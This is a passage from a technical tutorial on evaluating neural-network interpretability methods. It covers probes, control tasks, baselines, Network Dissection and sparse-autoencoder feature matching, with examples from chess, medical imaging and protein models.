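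The network's activations surely encode its diagnosis. A probe that uses only the diagnosis, and predicts consolidation whenever the diagnosis is pneumonia, is right on 900 of the 1,000 images. Its accuracy and AUROC are both 0.90, even if the network encodes nothing about consolidation.

The remedy is to take 50 images from each cell. In this set of 200, half of the patients with pneumonia have consolidation, as do half of those without pneumonia, so the same probe gets 100 right, the number expected by chance. The training set needs balancing too, because otherwise a probe may learn the shortcut and fail the test even when the network encodes the concept. Balancing this way discards 800 images. Researchers can instead keep every image and count those in the small cells nine times as heavily, but the result will still depend mostly on the 100 images in those cells.

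Balancing is impossible if a cell is empty. *Discover and Cure* (2023) gives the example of a dataset in which every cat appears with a bed, so nothing in the data can separate the two concepts. A table of how often each pair of concepts occurs together reveals such cases. Researchers then have to find or make pictures of cats without beds, or else report the two as a single concept.

Other shortcuts lie in the form of the input. A program can classify viral pneumonia as a kind of pneumonia without any medical knowledge, because the first name contains the second. If the urgent cases in a dataset come from one hospital and the routine ones from another, a probe may detect the hospital rather than the urgency. Researchers can check for such shortcuts by training a simple classifier on the suspicious property alone, such as word overlap, text length or hospital, and using its score as a baseline.

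Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a way to measure shortcuts that nobody has listed in advance. For example, they collected images without horses that a horse probe had wrongly classified as horses, then trained a second probe to tell these from other images without horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way detected the concept with 74% accuracy despite never seeing an example of it in training, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones cut the accuracy of ordinary probes from 82.9% to 55.1%. No method scored above 60.7% on these images, including probes trained on outlines of the objects, so some of the drop may be because the edited images look odd.

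Related examples can also inflate a score if some are in the training set and others in the test set. Two X-rays of the same patient share ribs, scars and perhaps a pacemaker, which a probe can learn to recognise. Splitting the data by patient, by family of similar proteins or by game keeps related examples together. Simon and Zou describe no step to keep similar proteins in the same half, but they trained their features without the labels, so any leak affects only the choice of feature and threshold.

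McGrath and colleagues split their chess data by position rather than by game. For quantities, they used 100,000 training positions from a pool of 100,000 games. If every game contributed equally, about 63% of the test positions would come from the same game as at least one training position. Many of these pairs would be dozens of moves apart, so the overlap may have little effect on the scores, but splitting by game would eliminate it.

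### Matched pairs

Even a perfectly balanced set doesn't guarantee that a probe uses only the concept's features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can mix in features of the task even when the concept's own features would give 100% accuracy. This can happen because many probes look for the boundary with the widest margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest example), and adding a task feature can widen the margin.

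Two activations are enough to show this. Let the first carry consolidation and the second the diagnosis, with one group of images at each of these points:

| Group | Activations | First activation | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation, pneumonia | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Consolidation, no pneumonia | (3, −1) | 3 | 2 |
| No consolidation, pneumonia | (−3, 1) | −3 | −2 |
| No consolidation, no pneumonia | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |

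The first activation alone classifies every group correctly, with a margin of 1. The sum also classifies every group correctly, and the probe will use it because its margin is larger, at 2/√2, or about 1.41. Having equal numbers in the four groups doesn't change this, because the margin depends only on the nearest points. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since both probes score 100%. But changing the diagnosis while keeping the consolidation the same moves an image from (1, 1) to (1, −1), which lowers the sum from 2 to 0 and leaves the first activation unchanged.

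Researchers therefore build matched pairs, two inputs that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. They take an input with the concept, find the smallest edit that removes it, then recompute every other label and discard the pair if any has changed. They also need control pairs, in which an edit of similar size leaves the concept alone. For a pin in chess, they might move the valuable piece out of the line of attack, and for the control, move the same piece between two squares off that line. A probe passes if its score changes within the matched pairs but not within the control pairs. Both inputs in a pair must go on the same side of the train-test split.

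Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) provide a ready-made case in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the AlphaZero study with grandmasters. In one position they analyse, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. With a black pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, but without the pawn there White is lost. The two versions of the position differ by one pawn, and chess analysis shows which way the evaluation should change.

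### Knowledge that experts lack

All these tests start from what experts already know, so they miss any knowledge that experts lack. Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found in ESM-2. The rest may reflect undiscovered biology or nothing of interest, and we cannot tell which from the labels.

Schut and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from AlphaZero's activations to concepts that people might learn. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. For a given position, they compared the activations z⁺ along the continuation its search selected with the activations z⁻ along worse ones. They then looked, without using human labels, for a direction v such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. They chose the v whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, so that it involved few activations.

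Most of the directions were of little use, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to a network. Schut and colleagues chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, with random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept directions that were easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games, and removed 27.1% of the rest. It is a rough measure of novelty, since a known idea that people rarely get to play could pass it.

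Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
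| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which is hard to reconcile with how much the changes varied between concepts. If scores change by whole puzzles, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be chance but is much weaker evidence of improvement.

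It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may only have primed them to look for strange moves, and that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters also had no control group, although the student networks had a control. Comparing them with a second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before trying the same puzzles would show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

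## Testing whether the knowledge can be read from the activations

Once experts' labels exist, it is easy to train a probe to predict them from a network's activations, but harder to work out how much of the probe's score is due to the network's training and how much to the input or the probe itself.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose that researchers have labelled a set of scans or chess positions for a concept and split them into training, validation and test sets. They then take five steps:

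1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run every example through the network and save the activations at each layer. If a layer keeps a separate list for each position in the input but the label applies to the whole input, average the lists.
3. Fit a separate linear probe for each layer on the training set. Choose the strength of its regularisation (a penalty on large weights) on the validation set.
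4. Score each probe on the test set.
5. Repeat with other random splits and, where possible, with networks trained from other random seeds.

Scores on the training set can be badly misleading. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of language models, 591 nonlinear probes fitted their training data well, but 426 of them scored far lower on test data. Repeating the procedure with different examples and retrained networks shows how much a score depends on each. Researchers who report only the best layer should choose it on the validation set, since the highest of 20 test scores is probably high partly by luck.

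For a yes-or-no concept, the usual linear probe is logistic regression. It turns the activations h into a probability

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

−(1/N) Σ [c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here c is 1 if an example has the concept and 0 if not, and N is the number of examples. The first part penalises confident mistakes, and λ sets the strength of the regularisation. For a quantity such as force, the probe uses w·h + b directly as its prediction and minimises the squared error.

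The simpler method that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested is the difference of means:

v = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it)

The probe's score for a new example is v·h, and a natural threshold lies halfway between the two groups' average scores.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose one activation equals c + n, where n is random noise, and a second equals n alone. The difference of means is (1, 0), which leaves the noise in the score. Logistic regression can learn the direction (1, −1), which cancels the noise and recovers c exactly. Logistic regression is therefore the better detector when there are enough examples to learn how the activations vary together. With few examples, the difference of means is often safer. It also describes more directly how the activations change when the concept is present, so it is commonly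 used for steering. *Physics Steering* (2025), for example, used it to find directions for vorticity and diffusion in a model of physical simulations.

A probe direction computed as a difference of means has little capacity to memorise labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that if researchers compute the direction on one set of examples and score it on another, they can no longer adjust the probe's capacity. But the direction still includes every other average difference between the two groups of examples, so researchers need to balance the groups carefully.

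### When the probe learns the concept itself

The main objection to probing is that a strong probe might learn the concept from the labels while the network merely passes the input along, a problem called "decoding from the retina." For example, if a layer of a chess network preserves the whole board, a strong enough probe could learn to find pins by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how easily a probe can learn labels that the network can't know. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. No network could have learned these tags in advance, so the probe had to memorise them. They defined

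selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe could have got most of its score by memorising words. Selectivity shows only that it had the capacity to do this, not that it did.

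Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because words are easier to identify from the first layer, and the probe uses that information.

Control labels need to be assigned to something that recurs in the data, which for language is the word. If every example gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new examples, and the control score stays at chance however much the probe can memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed successive steps of a model's reasoning. Success depended partly on a step's position in the chain, so the control gave each position a fixed random label. For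 a protein model, researchers could give each short sequence of amino acids a random label.

Subtracting the control score can mislead when that score is negative. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), some control probes had to predict values for words they had never seen, and did worse than always guessing the mean. This gave them a negative R², and subtracting it made the selectivity higher than the real probe's score. Researchers should report both scores as well as the selectivity.

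*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high control score comes only from the probe. Its method reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes random tags for those words easy to learn, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe.

### Raw inputs and untrained networks

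Two further baselines test whether the network's training affected the probe's result, which selectivity cannot show. One trains the same kind of probe on the raw input, which shows how easily the concept can be read before the network processes the input. The other trains the probe on activations from a network of the same design with random weights.

An untrained network can be a strong baseline. Its random layers produce many nonlinear combinations of the input, and some of these may work better for a linear probe than the input itself. It also tends to give similar inputs similar activations. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) used a protein model with random weights to measure how much a probe can predict from basic similarity between sequences.

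In the following invented example, half of the test cases have the concept, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained network, real labels | 0.90 |
| Trained network, random control labels | 0.62 |
| Raw inputs, real labels | 0.84 |
| Untrained network, real labels | 0.86 |

The selectivity is 0.28, which looks good. But the untrained network already gets 0.86, so the gain over the best baseline is only 0.04. The best baseline is wrong on 14% of cases and the probe on the trained network is wrong on 10%, which gives

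share of remaining error removed = 1 − 0.10/0.14 = 0.29

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses this formula with the error on control labels as the denominator. If the denominator is the best baseline's error instead, the formula measures what training added. A fair summary is that training made the concept somewhat easier to read, but that most of the 0.90 was available without training.

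Even the 0.04 gain could be noise if the test set is small. If the two probes' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.032 with 200 test cases, so the gain is 1.2 standard errors. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.015 and the gain is 2.8 standard errors. When both probes are evaluated on the same cases, a test based on the cases where only one of them is right is usually more precise.

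### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. They imagine a sender who knows the activations and the labels, and a receiver who knows only the activations. The sender needs fewer bits to transmit the labels when the activations predict them better.

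In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels go without any prediction, at a cost of log₂K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the first 100 cost 100 bits. With one network's activations, the probe immediately gets the cost down to 0.5 bits per label, for a total of 550 bits. With another's, the next 100 labels cost 0.9 bits each, the following 200 cost 0.8, and only the last 600 cost 0.5, for a total of 650. The two probes end up equally good, but the first network made the concept easier to learn.

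Their other version counts the cost of describing the probe itself:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | activations)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that is fixed before training, and β is the distribution learned in training. The KL divergence measures how far β has moved from α, and E is the average over probes drawn from β. A more complicated probe takes more bits to describe.

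Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with random tags. On ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the online code needed 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Of the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. Description length also distinguished trained layers from randomised ones more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7% when they randomised ELMo's layers above the input, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

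Description length must still be compared with the other baselines, because a concept that is obvious in the raw input also has a short code. The number of bits also depends on the number of examples, the type of probe and the block size, so a figure from one study means little in another.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Layers can make information easier for a limited probe to extract, although they cannot create it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) quantifies this by measuring information relative to what an observer can compute. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but someone who cannot break the code can use none of it, so decrypting the message creates usable information.

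To define it, they choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty left after seeing X is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve when predicting the concept C:

H_V(C | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(c | x)

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best prediction made without X:

I_V(X → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | X)

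If V contains every possible function, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, which no processing can increase. If V contains linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information equals R² times the variance of the quantity, up to a choice of units. The R² of a linear probe therefore already measures usable information.

In the invented example, suppose that every probe gives each of its answers a probability equal to its overall accuracy. The usable information, out of a possible 1 bit, is then 0.531 bits from the trained network, 0.416 from the untrained one and 0.366 from the raw input. Training therefore added 0.115 bits that a linear probe can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version, which measures how much usable information the activations add when the probe is also given another attribute. This helps when labels are confounded, for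 example when a probe for lung consolidation might only be detecting the diagnosis.

The result depends on V, and the theory doesn't specify which family of predictors to use for a particular network. The definition also assumes unlimited data, and estimates from a finite sample tend to be too high. *Ordered V-information Growth* finds this bias even for small neural networks. The paper corrects for the bias by subtracting the estimate for independent variables, but notes that this can subtract too much when the predictors are complex.

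### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero is the classic case because they tracked many concepts across the network's layers and over the course of training. They trained a linear probe at every layer for each of the Stockfish and custom concepts described earlier. They penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most weights to zero, so each probe relied on a small share of a layer's activations. For numerical concepts, they set aside 30,000 positions each for validation and testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the positive and negative examples.

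They repeated all this for checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points during a million training steps. Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score. Their accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, R² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Many other concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

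The layer where probes were most accurate also varied by concept. Probes for whether the opponent threatened checkmate improved all the way through the network. Accuracy for threats in general and for material imbalances peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The network may have used this information and discarded it, or converted it into a form that a linear probe can't read. Probes for several pawn concepts weren't accurate in any layer.

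Many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations than from the raw board. Comparing against this baseline also identified trivial concepts, such as the number of pieces on each side. A probe could read that number from the board, so a high score for it was not evidence of learning. The early checkpoints are a second useful baseline because they have the same architecture as the final network but almost none of its training.

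McGrath and colleagues used another, weaker control, in which they gave each position a random number and trained probes to predict it. Because they had removed duplicate positions, no probe, however strong, could have predicted these numbers on the test set. Giving each arrangement of pawns a random number would have tested memorisation better, because the same arrangement persists for many moves.

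Restricting the probe to a few activations could also have lowered some scores. McGrath and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a grid of activations that marks an enemy queen wherever it can be captured. A sparse probe might keep only the squares where captures are most common and miss some cases, even though the activations record all of them.

### Brain scans and fluid flow

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) shows how baselines can change the conclusion. Rahbar probed two models trained on medical scans, one on about 41,000 brain scans and the other on CT scans, and an untrained copy. The main dataset contained brain scans of 546 people from six hospitals and research centres. Rahbar scored the probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and averaged the main results over 50 random splits.

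Probes at the deepest layer identified where a scan was made about as well in an untrained copy of the model (a score of 0.956) as in the model trained on brain scans (0.948), so the trained model's score is not evidence that it learned this from training. The raw image, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, gave a score of 0.95 on a subset of the people.

For age, sex and autism diagnosis, Rahbar made 30 comparisons between a trained model and the untrained one. Over 50 splits, the trained model was ahead by at least 0.05 in one comparison and the untrained model in nine. On a single split, five comparisons had favoured training. The largest of these advantages, 0.241 against 0.084 for diagnosis, shrank to 0.023 over the 50 splits. All the models predicted these attributes poorly, so Rahbar cannot say whether the comparison would have detected a real benefit of training.

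The study also shows why both baselines are necessary. In a separate test on measurements of brain activity, a probe on the raw data predicted age with an R² of 0.507, but a probe on the output of a single random layer reached only 0.05. Someone who compared a trained network only with an untrained one might credit training with information that a probe could already read from the raw data.

Even a clear gain over both baselines may not come from learning the laws of the field. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, trained one network to predict simulated fluid flow and another on the same starting flows evolving under invented, unphysical rules. Probes read the amount of swirling and the number of vortices better from the second network. Training on moving images evidently helped, but not because the motion was physically correct.

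Modgil had also set the passing criteria before seeing the test data. The network trained on real fluid dynamics had to clearly beat an untrained one on at least three of five quantities. At least one of those three had to measure the flow's geometry, so that reading the flow's strength would not be enough. The trained network beat the untrained one on three quantities, but none of them measured geometry, and one of the three gains fell below the threshold after a check for sensitivity to small image shifts.

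### Linear or nonlinear probes

Linear probes are useful because they have less room to work out the concept themselves. They also give a direction that researchers can examine. The network's next step usually begins with weighted sums of the activations, so whatever a linear probe can read is readily available to the rest of the network. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, the most selective probes were linear or nearly linear.

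Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that more flexible probes can generalise worse. They used probes to predict the internal energy of a turbulent gas in simulations with conditions outside the training range. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.83 for a linear probe and 0.72 for a nonlinear probe on the best network's activations, and 0.32 for a linear probe on the raw input.

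The raw-input comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the two probes had different forms. The input includes the pressure at every point, and the internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the gas. The probe on the activations used the same weights at every point and added up the results, which matches this formula. The raw-input probe had to learn a separate weight for each point. With shared weights, it could probably have recovered the energy almost exactly, so a fair baseline would use the same kind of probe on the raw input as on the activations.

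However, a network doesn't have to store concepts linearly. Suppose that two activations are each +1 or −1 and that a concept is present when they match. If all four combinations are equally common, no linear probe can exceed 75% accuracy, but a small nonlinear probe can get every case right. Hewitt and Liang found a less extreme case when they probed ELMo for grammatical links between words. Nonlinear probes remained the most accurate even after tuning for selectivity, at 92.8% against 91.0%. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that a probe's simplicity is not enough to justify conclusions drawn from it.

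In practice, linear and nonlinear probes often give similar results. Rahbar's nonlinear probes scored within 0.02 of the linear ones at identifying the scanning site. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe did poorly on one set of networks, and a nonlinear probe recovered nothing more. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA, uses logistic regression and checks that nonlinear probes rank the models similarly.

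Researchers can reasonably start with a linear probe and then try a small nonlinear one, as long as they use the same probes on the baselines. With enough data, a sufficiently powerful probe will learn any concept that a program can compute from the input, whether it is applied to the trained network, the untrained one (unless its random layers have lost the information) or the raw input. The trained network then shows no advantage over the baselines, even if it encodes the concept perfectly. Researchers therefore need to limit the probe, and they should state which limit they chose.

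### What a good probe score allows one to say

*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the work on control tasks, breaks the claim that a probe tests into five parts: the activations predict the concept, for a specified family of probes, after training in a specified way on specified data, on new examples, and better than a baseline does. For the invented network, one could say that a linear probe predicts the concept on new cases with 0.90 accuracy, compared with 0.86 for an untrained network and 0.84 for the raw input. If the gain holds across splits and seeds, one could add that training made the concept easier for a linear probe to read.

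The probe may get its score from a shortcut rather than the concept itself, and matched pairs can help rule this out. There is no R² threshold above which a concept counts as present, so "the network knows about king safety" is a poor summary of an R² of 0.75. The score also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Testing that requires changing the activations.

A low score is even harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes it as weak evidence that the concept is absent, because it shows only that a linear probe could not read the concept at the chosen point in the network. The network may encode the concept in another layer or in a nonlinear form, or the labels may be too noisy. Before concluding that a network lacks a concept, researchers should check that the same procedure can find a similar concept that they know the network encodes.

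## Matching single units and features to known concepts

A probe can draw on every activation in a layer, so even a perfect score doesn't show that any single part of the network corresponds to the concept. Researchers can also start with one part of the network and look for the concept it responds to. That part may be a unit, such as a single activation, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A match gives them something specific to examine and, later, to change. But a network has thousands of parts and experts have hundreds of concepts, so some pairs will match by chance.

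### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gave this kind of matching a score. They tested image classifiers on nearly 1,200 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, using images that mostly had labels for every pixel. A unit in such a network is a filter that scans the whole image and produces a coarse map of where it responds. Bau and colleagues set a threshold for each unit so that only 0.5% of all locations exceeded it. They enlarged the map to the size of the image, marked the area M above the threshold, and compared it with the area L that had the concept's label:

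IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The sums run over the images. IoU (intersection over union) is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counted as a detector only for its best-matching concept, and only if its IoU with that concept exceeded 0.04.

An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, because it corresponds to an F1 of only about 0.08. The two measures rank matches identically, since F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Scores are this low partly because the activation threshold is fixed. If a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if the unit never responds outside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

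They also tested whether random directions in activation space match concepts as well as single units do. They randomly rotated the activation space of a 256-unit layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. Rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Unit matching therefore measures whether the network's own units line up with the concepts, which probing does not measure. A layer can also encode a concept perfectly and have no detector for it.

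Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, suggest scoring units by recall, because a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts gets a low IoU for each. But a unit that detects cars will also have high recall for headlights, even if it responds to the rest of the car just as strongly. Massidda and Bacciu also use an ontology to add labels for broader concepts, so that every pixel labeled as a cat or a dog is also labeled as an animal. This expanded 672 object labels into 1,177 concepts.

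### Training a sparse autoencoder

Single units are often poor matches for concepts because a layer with 320 units can't have a separate unit for each of 433 protein concepts. The layer can still represent each concept as its own direction in activation space, an arrangement called superposition. The directions overlap, but this does little harm when few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder estimates these directions from the activations, without concept labels.

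In the standard version, an encoder turns the activations x into feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the b terms are constants that the autoencoder learns. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The columns of W_dec need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening them and shrinking z. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest features for each input.

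Researchers choose how many features the dictionary has. Simon and Zou expanded the 320 activations in each layer of their ESM-2 model into 10,240 features. Kendiukhov expanded the 1,152 activations in each layer of Geneformer into 4,608 features, with 32 active at a time, and concluded that the model represents at least 82,525 biological concepts. That figure mostly reflects the chosen dictionary size, because it is the total number of features across 18 layers (82,944) minus the 419 that were never active on a held-out sample.

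A dictionary is of little use if its reconstruction omits information the network uses. To check for this, researchers replace the original activations x with the reconstruction x̂ and run the rest of the network. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* did this for 17 proteins with ESMFold, which predicts a protein's shape from ESM-2's activations. The average error was 3.2 ångströms with the reconstruction and 2.9 with the original activations from the same layer.

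### Scoring features against annotations

Most annotations are yes or no, so scoring a feature against them requires a threshold on the feature's strength. Simon and Zou rescaled every feature so that its highest value across 50,000 proteins was 1, then tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. For each pair of feature and concept, they kept the threshold with the best F1.

The measured match between a feature and a concept depends heavily on how one counts recall. Suppose a feature is active on 60 residues (amino acids in a chain), 48 of which lie inside annotated domains. There are 10 domains with 500 residues in total, and the feature is active somewhere in 7 of the domains. Recall is 9.6% if one counts residues (48 of 500) and 70% if one counts domains (7 of 10).

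| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall per domain | 48/60 = 0.80 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Recall per residue | 48/60 = 0.80 | 48/500 = 0.10 | 0.17 |

Recall per domain makes sense if the feature could mark a domain by one characteristic spot, as a biologist might recognise an enzyme by its active site. Recall per residue is better when the concept applies to each residue separately, such as binding a metal ion, or when the claim is that the feature marks where a domain begins and ends. A feature with an F1 of 0.17 doesn't mark those boundaries. Reporting both numbers takes little extra work.

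The 0.75 also needs a baseline. Suppose each domain takes up 50 of the 80 residues in its protein, and all 60 active residues lie in the same seven proteins. If the feature responded only to the protein family and was active at random positions within each protein, its precision would be 50/80, or 0.63. It would almost certainly be active in all seven domains, so its F1 would be 0.66. Most of the 0.75 could therefore come from detecting the family. For real data, shuffling a feature's active positions within each protein gives this baseline.

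### Counting features and counting concepts

Researchers summarise a whole dictionary by the share of features that match some concept, or by the share of concepts that have a matching feature. If 1,000 of 10,000 features match a concept, but together they cover only 20 of 400 concepts, the first share is 10% and the second is 5%. Adding another 1,000 features that match the same 20 concepts would raise the first share but not the second.

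Simon and Zou counted up to 2,548 matches per layer between features and concepts with an F1 above 0.5, covering up to 143 of their 433 concepts. Among ESM-2's own activations, they counted at most 46 matches per layer, covering 15 concepts. These counts exaggerate the difference, because there were 32 times as many features as activations. The matches equal 25% of the number of features and 14% of the number of activations. The 25% probably overstates the share of features that match a concept, since they state elsewhere that Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features. Their method counts pairs of features and concepts, so a feature that matches two concepts would be counted twice.

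The number of concepts matched is better evidence, but a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each one. To control for this, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, trained new autoencoders of the same size on the scrambled model and repeated the scoring. The scrambled model still had hundreds of features for particular amino acids, but none that matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot. Amino acids are in the input, so features for them can appear even in a random network, as features for single words did in random language models. Recognising a zinc finger requires information from many positions, so it is a much stricter test of what training added.

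*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* compared ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters, using a dictionary of 20,480 features for each. It also compared TopK with a Matryoshka design, which has to reconstruct the activations from a small group of features and again from successively larger groups that contain it.

| Model and autoencoder | Matching pairs | Concepts covered, of 476 |
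|---|---|---|
| 8 million, Matryoshka | 287 | 72 |
| 8 million, TopK | 844 | 95 |
| 3 billion, Matryoshka | 2,677 | 233 |
| 3 billion, TopK | 2,461 | 233 |

For the small model, TopK produced almost three times as many matching pairs as Matryoshka but covered only a third more concepts. The larger model did clearly better on both measures, but its advantage was uneven across kinds of concept. It covered about 76% of domains and at most 16% of short motifs. These figures are not comparable with those of Simon and Zou, who covered 143 concepts in the same small model with a dictionary half the size. Coverage evidently depends on the layer, the autoencoder and the list of concepts as well as on the network.

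The two counts can rank networks in opposite orders. *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) trained a general-purpose language model to predict protein structures from the activations of the protein model ESM-C, and then to name proteins' functions. The paper's autoencoders had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. It labeled a feature only if the feature predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did.

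| Autoencoder trained on | Features with a label | Active-site concepts covered, of 69 | Binding-site concepts covered, of 141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 7 | 17 |
| RumiFold before function training | 13.6% | 13 | 32 |
| RumiFold after function training | 13.7% | 19 | 35 |

ESM-C has the largest share of labelled features but covers the fewest functional sites, because most of its labelled features detect protein families. Someone who used the first column to choose a network for studying active sites would choose the wrong one. Function training barely changed the share of labelled features, but it added six active-site concepts.

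Only 1.1% of features in the untrained dictionary qualified for a label, which shows that the labelling rule allows few chance matches and that training the autoencoder mattered. The comparison doesn't show that training the network mattered, because it leaves RumiFold's own weights unchanged. Simon and Zou's scrambled model is a test of that for ESM-2, and the ESM-C row is a partial test for RumiFold. Lu and colleagues note that they have not switched any of these features on or off, so the labels describe only what the features respond to.

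Comparing networks with different numbers of features requires a further correction, because a network with more features has more chances to match a concept. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) clusters every network's features into the same number of groups before scoring them.

### Enrichment tests

Some annotations describe sets instead of positions. A biological pathway, for example, is a list of genes that work together. To match a feature to a pathway, researchers list the genes that activate the feature most strongly and test whether the pathway's genes are over-represented among them.

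Suppose that 5 of a feature's top 20 genes belong to a pathway that contains 5% of all genes. One would expect 1 of the 20 by chance. The probability of getting at least 5 is

P = Σ C(20, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 20

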